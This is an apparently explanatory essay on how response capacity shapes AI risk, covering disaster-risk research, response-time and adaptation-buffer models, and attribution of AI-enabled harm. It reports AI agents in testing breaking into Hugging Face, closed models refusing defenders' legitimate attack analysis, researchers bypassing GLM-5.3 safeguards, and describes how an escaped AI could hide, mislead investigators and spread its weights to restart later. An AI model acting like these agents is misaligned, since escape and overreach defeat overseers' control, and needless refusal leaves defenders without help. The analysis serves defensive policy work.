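# How the capacity to respond affects which AI capabilities are dangerous

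## Why the same AI capability can be more dangerous in one place than in another

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software, writing a persuasive message or explaining a laboratory procedure. Most capabilities can be used for good or bad ends, and the harm from a bad use depends partly on the deployment environment, meaning the country, sector or network in which people use a model, with its institutions and defences. Response capacity is the ability of developers, governments and society to detect, trace, contain and recover from AI-enabled harm. It differs widely between countries and changes within a country over time. The same capability may therefore do little damage in one deployment environment and a great deal in another.

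### Two ways of defining danger

Developers of the most advanced systems mostly judge danger by testing the model. Before release, their staff or outside evaluators check whether it can, for instance, carry out the stages of a cyberattack or guide an untrained person towards a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says that release must stop or stronger safeguards must apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, and several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons.

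Testing a model against capability thresholds before release has clear advantages. A developer controls its model and can examine it before anyone uses it, but can't do the same for the world's hospitals and power grids. The thresholds also partly account for the outside world, since "meaningful help" depends on what a novice could manage without the model. But they usually leave out whether the police would notice the novice, or whether a clinic would recognise the first cases. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability tests therefore have limited power to predict risk, and that assessments before release focus too narrowly on them. It borrows the phrase "context gap" for the missing study of people and institutions around the model, and notes that Microsoft and Google DeepMind acknowledge this gap in their own documents.

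Disaster researchers treat danger as a relation between the thing that strikes and the place it strikes, whereas a test score measures danger as a property of the model alone and is the same in Oslo as in Port-au-Prince. The researchers have a term for each part of that relation. The *hazard* is the event or process that can do harm, such as an earthquake, a storm or, in the case of AI, the misuse or failure of a capable model. *Exposure* is the people, property and systems within the hazard's reach. *Vulnerability* is the set of existing conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm, such as weak hospitals or outdated software. *Coping capacity* is the resources and systems available to respond and recover right after a shock, and *adaptive capacity* is the ability to change laws, systems and habits over months or years so that later shocks do less harm.

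*The measurement of disaster risk* applies these distinctions to tropical cyclones in the provinces of the Philippines. It measures hazard by rainfall and wind speed, exposure by factors including population and topography, and vulnerability by factors including economic development, urbanisation and the quality of local government. All three groups of measures helped explain why some provinces lost more lives than others.

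Gandhi and colleagues apply the concepts of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity to AI. In a biological attack, poor public health would count as vulnerability, a stockpile of medicines as coping capacity, and a rule that suppliers must screen orders for synthetic DNA as adaptive capacity. These categories overlap, since a weak hospital is both a vulnerability and a lack of coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered removing the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all, but they judged that nobody could measure this in practice.

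Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use limits a country's exposure to failures in AI systems because it relies on them less. But it gives little protection against misuse, since a criminal abroad can use AI to write to anyone with an email account.

### The evidence from earthquakes and storms

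*Natural Hazards, UnNatural Disasters* (2010), a report from the World Bank and the United Nations, argues that earthquakes, droughts, floods and storms are natural, but the deaths and damage result from what people do and fail to do. That year, Chile had a magnitude 8.8 earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's magnitude 7.0 earthquake. Yet some 550 people died in Chile in the following month, according to the Australian news site Crikey, against an estimated 300,000 in Haiti. Lower estimates put the Haitian toll at 200,000 to 250,000. Part of the gap comes from exposure, because the Haitian earthquake struck a densely populated capital. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of exposure from that of building codes and emergency services.

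To separate these causes, the economist Matthew Kahn compared many countries in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005). According to Crikey, his data covered 73 countries from 1980 to 2002, with more than 4,000 disasters and over 800,000 deaths. Kahn related each country's yearly deaths to its geography, income and institutions, using measures such as democracy, the rule of law, the quality of regulation and the control of corruption. Income had little bearing on how many disasters a country experienced but a large bearing on how many people died. Kahn estimated that a nation of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with stronger institutions also had fewer deaths. The paper opens with a comparison of fourteen major earthquakes in India, which killed 32,117 people, about 2,300 each,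 and eighteen in the United States, which killed 143, about eight each.

Later research has kept the outline of this finding and made the details less certain. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, reviewed dozens of studies and found poverty to be their common theme, with bad government the next most frequent. But many of them, Kahn's included, draw on a database called EM-DAT, which records only events that did substantial harm. A flood that good defences stopped never enters it. (A register of AI incidents would have the same blind spot: the better the response, the fewer the entries.)

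Tol's tests gave mixed results. In EM-DAT, corruption had no significant effect and democracies recorded more disasters. In a second dataset, which draws on instruments such as seismographs and rain gauges and so includes harmless events, countries with higher tax revenues were less likely to suffer any deaths from an extreme event, but the events that did kill people killed more of them. Tol attributes this to larger public sectors preventing the smaller disasters, which makes the remaining ones worse on average. When he compared each country only with itself over time, only the results for income and the severity of the event remained. This is weak evidence that institutions don't matter, because they change too slowly for such a test to detect much.

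Mercer and Reed (2013) cast stronger doubt on Kahn's income result in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"*. They reran an influential 2007 study by Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore, which covered disasters in 151 countries, and reproduced its results exactly. But when they updated the data and tried other reasonable statistical methods, the link between national income and deaths, which Kahn had also reported, was no longer reliable. They call it "inherently fragile". Only economic losses as a share of national output remained reliably smaller in richer countries. Mercer and Reed tested the size of government but not its quality, so their work leaves Kahn's finding on institutions largely unchallenged.

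Studies that measure the hazard itself provide better evidence on institutions. Tennant's dissertation, *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, examined more than a thousand cyclones from 1979 to 2016 and found fewer deaths where national government was more effective, even after controlling for how many people each cyclone exposed to strong wind and rain. A related 2020 paper by Tennant and Gilmore covered 67 countries and, as the review *Hurricanes and Health Equity* explains, scored governments on their public policy and service delivery. In the extreme case, Cyclone Nargis killed more than 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, while storms of similar wind speed killed far fewer elsewhere that year, according to the news report *Effective government saves lives in cyclones, other disasters*.

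A country's capacity to respond can also change over time. Bangladesh, one of the most flood-prone countries in the world, has sharply cut its flood deaths over several decades, and PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* credits early warning, local preparedness and accountable institutions. When Cyclone Amphan arrived in 2020, millions of people evacuated in time. But Bangladesh is one case, and the cross-country studies show only correlations. Tol asks for research that could establish cause, for example by following government reforms. The claim that institutions matter seems well supported, but how much they matter is not settled.

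Weak defenses matter even more with AI than with storms, because a criminal with a capable model can search for the worst-defended hospital, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on how well a coast is defended.

### From a capability to its impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies this way of thinking to AI by describing a causal chain with five links. Someone creates a capability (*development*), it becomes available to users (*diffusion*), and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, whether through malice or by accident (*use*). An *initial harm* follows, and then the wider *impact*.

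Society can intervene before any of these links. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or offer it only through a monitored interface. Adaptation reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or its spread. Bernardi and colleagues compare the first approach to cutting carbon emissions and the second to building flood defences. They divide adaptation into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or costlier; defence, which makes harmful use less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage after it has succeeded.

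Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses a new general-purpose model to write such messages automatically and sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gains access to secret files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

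Avoidance here might mean keeping staff names and contact details off public pages. It might also mean a credible threat of prosecution, because although punishment comes after the crime, the threat of it deters people beforehand. For defence, the company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy is still possible after the theft. The company may have planted misleading documents among the real ones, and the government can make it less attractive for engineers to sell the unwritten know-how needed to make full use of the files.

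Nearly all of these defenses depend on where they are used. A threat of prosecution works only if police can find the sender, and two-person approval works only if a company has enough staff to run it. The same is true of defenses against AI-generated media that misleads voters. In an extreme case, a country can hold the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. A country whose courts cannot overturn a result does not have that remedy, regardless of which model made the fake videos.

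Bernardi and colleagues give no formula, but the last part of their chain can be put roughly as a product:

*expected impact = number of harmful uses × chance that a use succeeds × average loss per success*

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the share that succeed, and remedy lowers the loss from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals using one model make 1,000 attempts on companies in a certain country, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million. In a second country, better policing halves the attempts, training cuts the success rate to 1%, and banks that freeze transfers quickly reduce the average loss to $40,000. The expected loss there is $200,000. Because the differences multiply, this is a fiftieth of the first country's loss, even though no single factor differs by more than five times.

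### Why the safe range moves

The AI systems worth deploying lie in a range. Below its lower end a model is too weak to be useful, and above its upper end the expected harm is more than a society will accept. On the relational view, the upper end depends on the surroundings as well as the model, so it can shift even when the models stay the same. Suppose both countries in the example will tolerate a loss of $1 million. The model is then far too dangerous for the first country but well within the limit for the second. If companies in the second country let their training lapse and the success rate rises back to 5%, the loss reaches exactly $1 million. If the police also become weaker, the loss exceeds the limit, even though the model hasn't changed.

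Improving a society's capacity to respond makes the same AI capability less dangerous, and this has a practical appeal because restrictions on models are blunt and hard to maintain. A restriction that withholds knowledge of viruses from a would-be attacker also withholds it from students and doctors. Restrictions also get harder to maintain as models become cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues note that the computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users find ways around safeguards, and thieves can steal models. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so if institutions decay after its release, the only option left is to rebuild the capacity to respond.

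The history of road safety is somewhat encouraging. The companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recounts that road deaths rose with the number of vehicles during the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped, as did changes to the car, such as seatbelts and airbags, so the example supports using both kinds of intervention. But progress was slow, and Bernardi and colleagues observe that societies also took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they understood them. AI capabilities spread faster than that, and some harms may be impossible to undo. If a capability's worst use kills many people before anyone notices, a later remedy cannot help them, so the capability may have to be strictly limited everywhere.

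Judging a capability in its surroundings therefore takes several steps:

1. Compare the time to serious harm with the response time, taking into account the adaptation buffer, Helen Toner's term for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.
2. Ask whether anyone would detect the harm and trace it to an AI system.
3. Establish whether the developer, or whoever controls the computing power, could contain that system.
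4. Check which legal powers a government has, and how fast it can use them.
5. For cyberattacks, find out how quickly defenders can repair software before attackers exploit it.
6. For biological harm, examine whether the public-health system could recognise and control an outbreak.
7. Measure these capacities country by country.
8. Set the limit on release, allowing for countries that differ widely and for harms that no response could reach in time.
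9. Weigh how far the evidence supports that limit.

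## Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of response

A response limits harm only if it works in time, so judging a capability starts with comparing time to serious harm with response time. Time to serious harm runs from the start of a misuse or failure until the damage is large or irreversible. Response time is the total time needed to detect the problem, trace it, decide what to do, act, and have the action take effect. If response time is shorter than time to serious harm, the deployment environment can probably cope with the capability; otherwise, responders can only deal with the aftermath.

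### The links in a response

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, copy its files and then lock them for ransom. Detection ends when someone notices the intruder. Attribution ends when investigators have established which AI system was involved and who, if anyone, directed it. Someone with the authority to act must then decide what to do, and staff must carry out the decision. Even then, the measure may need time to take effect. A software fix, for instance, doesn't protect users until it reaches their machines. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could attack the Firefox browser during that delay.

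When the steps follow one another, their durations add up:

*response time = detection + attribution + decision + action + taking effect*

The time to harm and the time to respond are measured from the same moment, so the harm is already under way before anyone knows about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that detection takes 10 days, attribution 5, decision 3 and action 1, and that the action needs another 40 days to take effect, for a total of 59 days. Halving the first four steps saves nine and a half days, whereas halving the last saves 20. If serious harm arrives after 30 days, even instant detection and an instant decision can't prevent it, because the action still needs 40 days to take effect. In this sense, the slowest step determines whether the response arrives in time. That step varies from country to country. A country with excellent monitoring may still lose weeks because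 no agency is sure it has the authority to order a shutdown.

Some steps can overlap. The hospital can disconnect its network before anyone knows which model the criminal used, so containment doesn't have to wait for attribution, though the police still need attribution to make an arrest. Planning can also nearly eliminate a step. If the hospital has agreed in advance that certain alarms justify disconnection, it needs almost no time to decide during an attack.

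AI can speed up both harm and response. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument for defenders is that attacks take time, and one for attackers is that defence involves more bureaucracy. An AI agent that explores a network in minutes leaves defenders less time to respond, while one that reads through security logs in minutes saves them time. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on which side AI will favour. Any comparison of the two speeds therefore has to start from a particular kind of attack and target.

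### Why averages mislead

Harms from the same capability can differ in speed by a factor of a hundred or more. Suppose a country needs 20 days to respond and faces ten incidents a year. Nine would take 60 days to become serious, and one would take a single day. The country would respond too late to the one-day incident, even though the average time to serious harm is about 54 days. If that incident shuts down a power grid, it may do more harm than the other nine combined.

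A better measure is the probability that response time is shorter than time to serious harm, with each kind of incident weighted by the loss it would cause. Response times should also be treated as a range rather than an average, since an agency that usually acts within a week may take two months when several incidents arrive at once. An average also doesn't account for attackers choosing when to strike, which Lohn lists among the advantages of offence. Someone who knows that a country responds slowly at weekends is more likely to attack then.

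The test simplifies by treating harm as if it became serious at a single moment. A late response may still prevent part of the damage, and how much it prevents depends on how the harm grows. Once a thief has copied the files, there is little further damage to prevent. In an epidemic, cases can double within days, so each day of delay adds more harm than the day before.

### The adaptation buffer

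Much of the preparation for a fast response takes far longer than an incident lasts. A hospital that needs 40 days to install a fix can't replace its old computers during an attack, so it needs enough warning to replace them beforehand.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) treats the adaptation buffer as the time for such work. Once a capability has appeared in the most advanced models, governments and companies can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

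Toner's essay responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI may help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks a policy of denying access indefinitely would fail because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of target.

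A *frontier target* concerns the most advanced systems at the time. A government might want to know who can train them. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so the number of organisations to watch stays small. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Once a model reaches that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Helping a novice commit a terrorist attack is a fixed capability, so restrictions on it become more invasive and less effective every year.

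Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, for instance by keeping their newest models private for a time. Researchers can give earlier warning, by forecasting a capability or by running trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A good forecast can let people start preparing before the capability exists. Toner judged in 2025 that the warning about biological weapons had already come, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

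The buffer adds another comparison to the test. During an incident, a country's response time has to be shorter than the time to serious harm, which depends mainly on its coping capacity. In the months before an incident, the country also needs enough adaptive capacity to finish its preparations before the buffer ends. If it adapts too slowly, it will still have the same response time when the next capability arrives.

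### How long the buffer is now

The release of an open-weight model conveniently marks the end of the buffer. Several groups estimate how far such models trail the frontier by finding the earliest closed model (one available only through its developer's service) that performed as well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity version of that index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and *How far behind are open models?*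 uses 17 benchmarks.

| Source | Date or model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |
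| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Various | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Part of the spread comes from whether people count the lag up to a model's release or up to the date of the estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December Raschka put it at 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's October figure also counts up to the date of the estimate, although the model it concerns, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160, between the 157 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and the 162 of GPT-5.5 from April. The lag at GLM-5.3's release was therefore four or five months, which fits AISI's range. The lag at release is the relevant one for the adaptation buffer, since it measures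 how long defenders had before anyone could download the capability. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The measured lag also depends on the test. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones make open-weight models look more capable than they are, perhaps because developers can train towards tests they can see. AISI found a lag of about four months on 70 short hacking tasks but nearly seven on a simulated corporate network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and they lack the active defenders of a real network.

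A real case is consistent with these figures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex cyberattacks on its own, and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores broadly support the comparison, with GLM-5.3 at 160, a little below Mythos Preview's 165. The defenders' head start had therefore lasted about five months at most.

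The buffer is longer for attackers who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model. The developer of Kimi K3, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the performance of frontier models reaches consumer hardware within a year. Developers may also have a capability in private before they release it, as Raschka points out, so a government that hears of it early gains some time. The buffer is shorter for attackers who can steal a closed model's weights or get around its safeguards, because they don't have to wait for an open-weight release.

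### When early access helps defenders

Holding back a model with strong hacking abilities is still useful if open-weight models take a few months to catch up and defenders can use that time, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight progress has settled the debate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to calculate how useful the delay is.

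In one policy Commey analyses, a developer gives a model to selected defenders and releases it to everyone after a window of length τ. The defenders gain a head start only if they finish deploying protection before the public release and before an adversary obtains a substitute model capable of the same attack.

Commey treats both waiting times as random. Defenders finish deployment at a rate μ, and the adversary finds a substitute at a rate λ. Each event has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, so a rate of 2 a year means an average wait of half a year.

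1. The probability that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt.
2. The probability that the adversary still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt).
3. Commey assumes that the two waits are independent, so the probability of both is the product, μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt.
4. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the probability of a real head start:

*P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))*

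The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the probability that the defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The factor in brackets is the probability that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Take Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95 a year, at which the adversary needs a little over a year on average, and a window of half a year. Suppose that defenders in one country deploy at μ = 2, or six months on average:

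*P = 2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) = 0.678 × 0.771 ≈ 52%*

In another country they deploy at μ = 0.7, or about 17 months on average:

*P = 0.7/1.65 × (1 − e^(−0.825)) = 0.424 × 0.562 ≈ 24%*

With the same model and the same six-month window, one country thus has an even chance of protection and the other has a chance of about one in four. Extending the window to a year would raise the slower country's chance to 34%, and even a window that never closed would raise it only to 42%, less than the faster country's chance with six months. Doubling the slower country's speed of deployment while keeping the six-month window would raise its chance to 41%, so with these figures, speeding up the defenders helps it more than holding the model back for longer.

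Commey gives a more extreme example, in which defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time, so it gives almost no protection despite its length.

Nobody has measured λ or μ, so these numbers are illustrative. Commey warns that the lag of open-weight models is not the same as the time a particular adversary needs to find a substitute. If we nevertheless assume that this time averages six and a half months, in line with Epoch AI's October figure, λ is about 1.85 and the two countries' chances fall to about 44% and 20%.

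The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the developer keeps to its announced schedule and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. The rates stay constant, so the adversary is as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in a given week months later. If the adversary had no chance of finding one during the first six months, the probabilities would be 63% and 30% instead of 52% and 24%. Waiting times are independent, which rules out a common shock such as an open-weight release that reaches everybody on the same day. The formula describes one representative deployment and leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven rollout and leaks from the selected defenders. Most of these omissions make the window look better than it is, but Commey also ignores protection from defenders outside the selected group who find their own substitutes during the window, which makes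 it look worse.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey finds that holding a model back can slow defenders more than the adversary, contrary to the assumption behind the formula. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can get a substitute by stealing weights, training a copy on another model's answers, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually has none of these options.

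In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of restriction, about 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have an equivalent model. Releasing the model at the start would have given everyone in both groups access, raising the adversaries' share by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

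An incident in July 2026 lends this some support. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. These safeguards slowed the defenders while they were responding to the attack. The staff completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often safeguards slow defenders or how long it takes a defender to get an exception.

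Early release is not necessarily safer. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may be unable to get a substitute, in which case a release gives them the full capability. Rates can also favour restriction. With λ at 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, immediate release would add 3.7 times as much expected capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year. A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and each of the four release policies was best in some of them. The shares depended heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and in 32% with wide ones. The choice of policy depends on more than timing, but anyone who claims that a restriction gains time should name the people it delays.

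### Harms that no response can reach

Some harms become irreversible before anyone notices them, so faster decisions and better-equipped responders cannot prevent them. Examples include a pathogen that spreads widely before the first diagnosis and the publication of dangerous model weights.

Lohn reports that many scholars regard the past effects of cyberattacks as small and reversible, though he also considers the argument that attacks might have catastrophic effects. Judging by past attacks, the response-time test suits much of cybersecurity better than it suits biological weapons.

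Preparation, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can still help where response cannot. But these measures have to be in place beforehand, and the buffer may not be long enough for that. Toner concedes that several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and that she wouldn't like society's chances if they did. She also mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the capability would appear at the frontier and in public on the same day. If a harm is irreversible and comes too fast for either preparation or response, restriction is the only option left, even if it eventually fails.

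### AI systems that work against the responders

The time harm takes and the time a response takes affect each other when the source of the harm can observe the response and adapt to it. Human attackers already do this when they hide for longer or strike sooner because the police are closing in. A sufficiently capable AI system that had escaped human control might interfere with every step of the response by concealing its activity, misleading investigators and leaving copies of itself where a shutdown wouldn't reach them. Improving the capacity to respond might then lead the system to cause harm faster.

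Toner excludes loss of control and AI takeover from her argument, writing that her post is "not about risks from AI models themselves." She reasons that societies have long experience with technologies that give bad people powerful tools, and usually cope by adapting. They have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Even a long adaptation buffer therefore can't show that a country is safe from AI takeover.

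Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, replies in effect that loss of control comes in degrees. He starts from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless. If it is extremely costly, responders can still contain the system, remove the threat and recover, and preparation affects how much they lose. The Hugging Face break-in was far milder than the cases Gruetzemacher has in mind, but it shows that people can still respond after agents exceed their limits. The staff reconstructed the attack and identified the affected passwords and keys.

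The speed of a loss of control matters as much as its severity. Gruetzemacher describes a slow kind, in which people come to depend on AI across many sectors over years and forget how to manage without it. Institutions have time to notice this and reverse it, if they are willing. But AI systems that interact with one another could also produce a chain of failures faster than any human can decide what to do, much as automated trading has caused sudden market crashes. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs designed in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading after a steep fall. They act without waiting for a human decision, and they work because a runaway process with no intentions of its own stops once they break the connections that drive it.

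A hostile system would be harder to respond to. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among ordinary people's devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the authorities relax their controls. He proposes increasingly severe measures, each kept in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. The best time to act would be shortly after the escape, while the system still depends on computers that responders can identify. He also suggests making some takeovers harder in advance, for example by installing physical switches that let people cut the power to energy infrastructure, so that a loss of control that would have been irreversible becomes very damaging but reversible.

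The proposal is a plan for events that haven't happened, and nobody has tested it against a capable opponent. It also leaves detection and verification to others, although a response can't start without detection. This omission matters most for the strongest measures. Some false alarms are tolerable if they only trigger an automatic cut-off for one data centre, but shutting down a whole country's power supply could endanger a great many people. Gruetzemacher would therefore generally reserve a national shutdown for cases in which responders are highly confident of the threat, and he accepts that they may not reach that confidence quickly.

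## Detecting harm and tracing it to an AI system

The people who first notice AI-enabled harm often don't know which system was involved, and those who could identify the system may not know about the harm. Detecting harm and tracing it to a system therefore depend on several parties combining what they know.

### Who can notice first

When a model runs on servers its developer controls, the developer can examine users' requests, the model's answers and the account behind them. If one customer asks for help attacking a dozen companies, the developer can notice the pattern before any of the companies does. But it generally can't see what the customer does with the answers.

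A company under attack may see strange logins, missing files or unapproved payments, but its records may not show that an AI model planned the attack. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, knows who pays for a machine and how much data it sends, but usually not what the customer is doing on it. A national cyber agency sees few attacks directly, but many victims report to it, so it can recognise when break-ins at, for example, a port and a bank belong to the same campaign.

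In a biological attack, a hospital would probably be the first to notice, when patients arrived with an unusual illness. The AI's help might have come months earlier, in a conversation on the attacker's laptop. Doctors can treat the patients without knowing about it, and perhaps nobody would ever find out.

Countries differ in which of these observers they have. A country without a working cyber agency may have nobody to connect the reports of separate victims. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop the leading models, so investigators elsewhere usually have to ask a foreign company for its records.

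### What hosted and open-weight models leave behind

Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or recall it. The developer therefore has no usage records when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

Investigators may find other records, such as the logs of a company that offers the open-weight model as an online service, or traces on a seized computer. But they have to locate that company or computer first, whereas with a hosted model they at least know whom to ask.

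The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), reports that open-weight models play a part in many incidents of misuse. Its priorities include tools for tracing harmful models and what they do, and ways to identify AI agents so that people can trace an action to the agent responsible. Neither is yet a standard part of an investigation.

Usage records have limits too. A criminal can open an account under a stolen identity, so the developer may know exactly what the model did but not who was using it. The records also help only if somebody looks at them in time. In the best-documented AI incident so far, the developer had extensive records but connected them to the harm only after the victim had ended the attack.

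### How long detection takes

Cybersecurity has long measured detection time as dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects it. Nobody has comparable figures for AI-enabled harms in general. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates cyberattacks, publishes dwell times every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lacks monitoring software.

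Detection times vary widely around the median. According to Zhang, who takes the distribution from Mandiant's report, 42% of intrusions lasted no more than a week before detection, 20% lasted between 8 and 30 days, 27% between 31 days and six months, 6% between six months and a year, and 6% more than a year. So if an intrusion takes 30 days to do serious harm, detection comes too late in about four cases out of ten, and if it takes a week, in nearly six out of ten. Tracing the intruder and deciding what to do take further time.

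Organisations tend to learn of an intrusion sooner when they detect it themselves. They found the first evidence in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. A press summary on longform.social gives a median time to detection of nine days for those cases, against 25 days when the warning came from outside. A country whose companies and hospitals can't monitor their own networks has to rely on these later warnings from outside.

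These figures probably make detection look faster than it is. Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, and its clients are organisations that could get a specialist firm to investigate. Some dwell times are also short only because the harm itself revealed the intruder, as when a gang locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom.

The figures also mostly describe human attackers. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches directly resulted from AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Even so, some stages of an attack have become too fast for people to interrupt. Often one criminal group breaks in and another does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often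 installs the second group's tools in advance. A minor alert that could once wait for hours may now be the only warning before the serious attack.

Late detection also makes tracing harder. Kutscher mentions intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organisations that kept their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time anyone noticed.

### Three questions of attribution

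Attribution requires answering three questions: whether AI was involved, which system it was, and who, if anyone, directed it. Investigators may answer one and not the others, and each answer makes different responses possible.

Containment and much of the recovery can begin without an answer to any of these questions. For example, a hospital can disconnect its network, replace stolen passwords, and restore files from backups.

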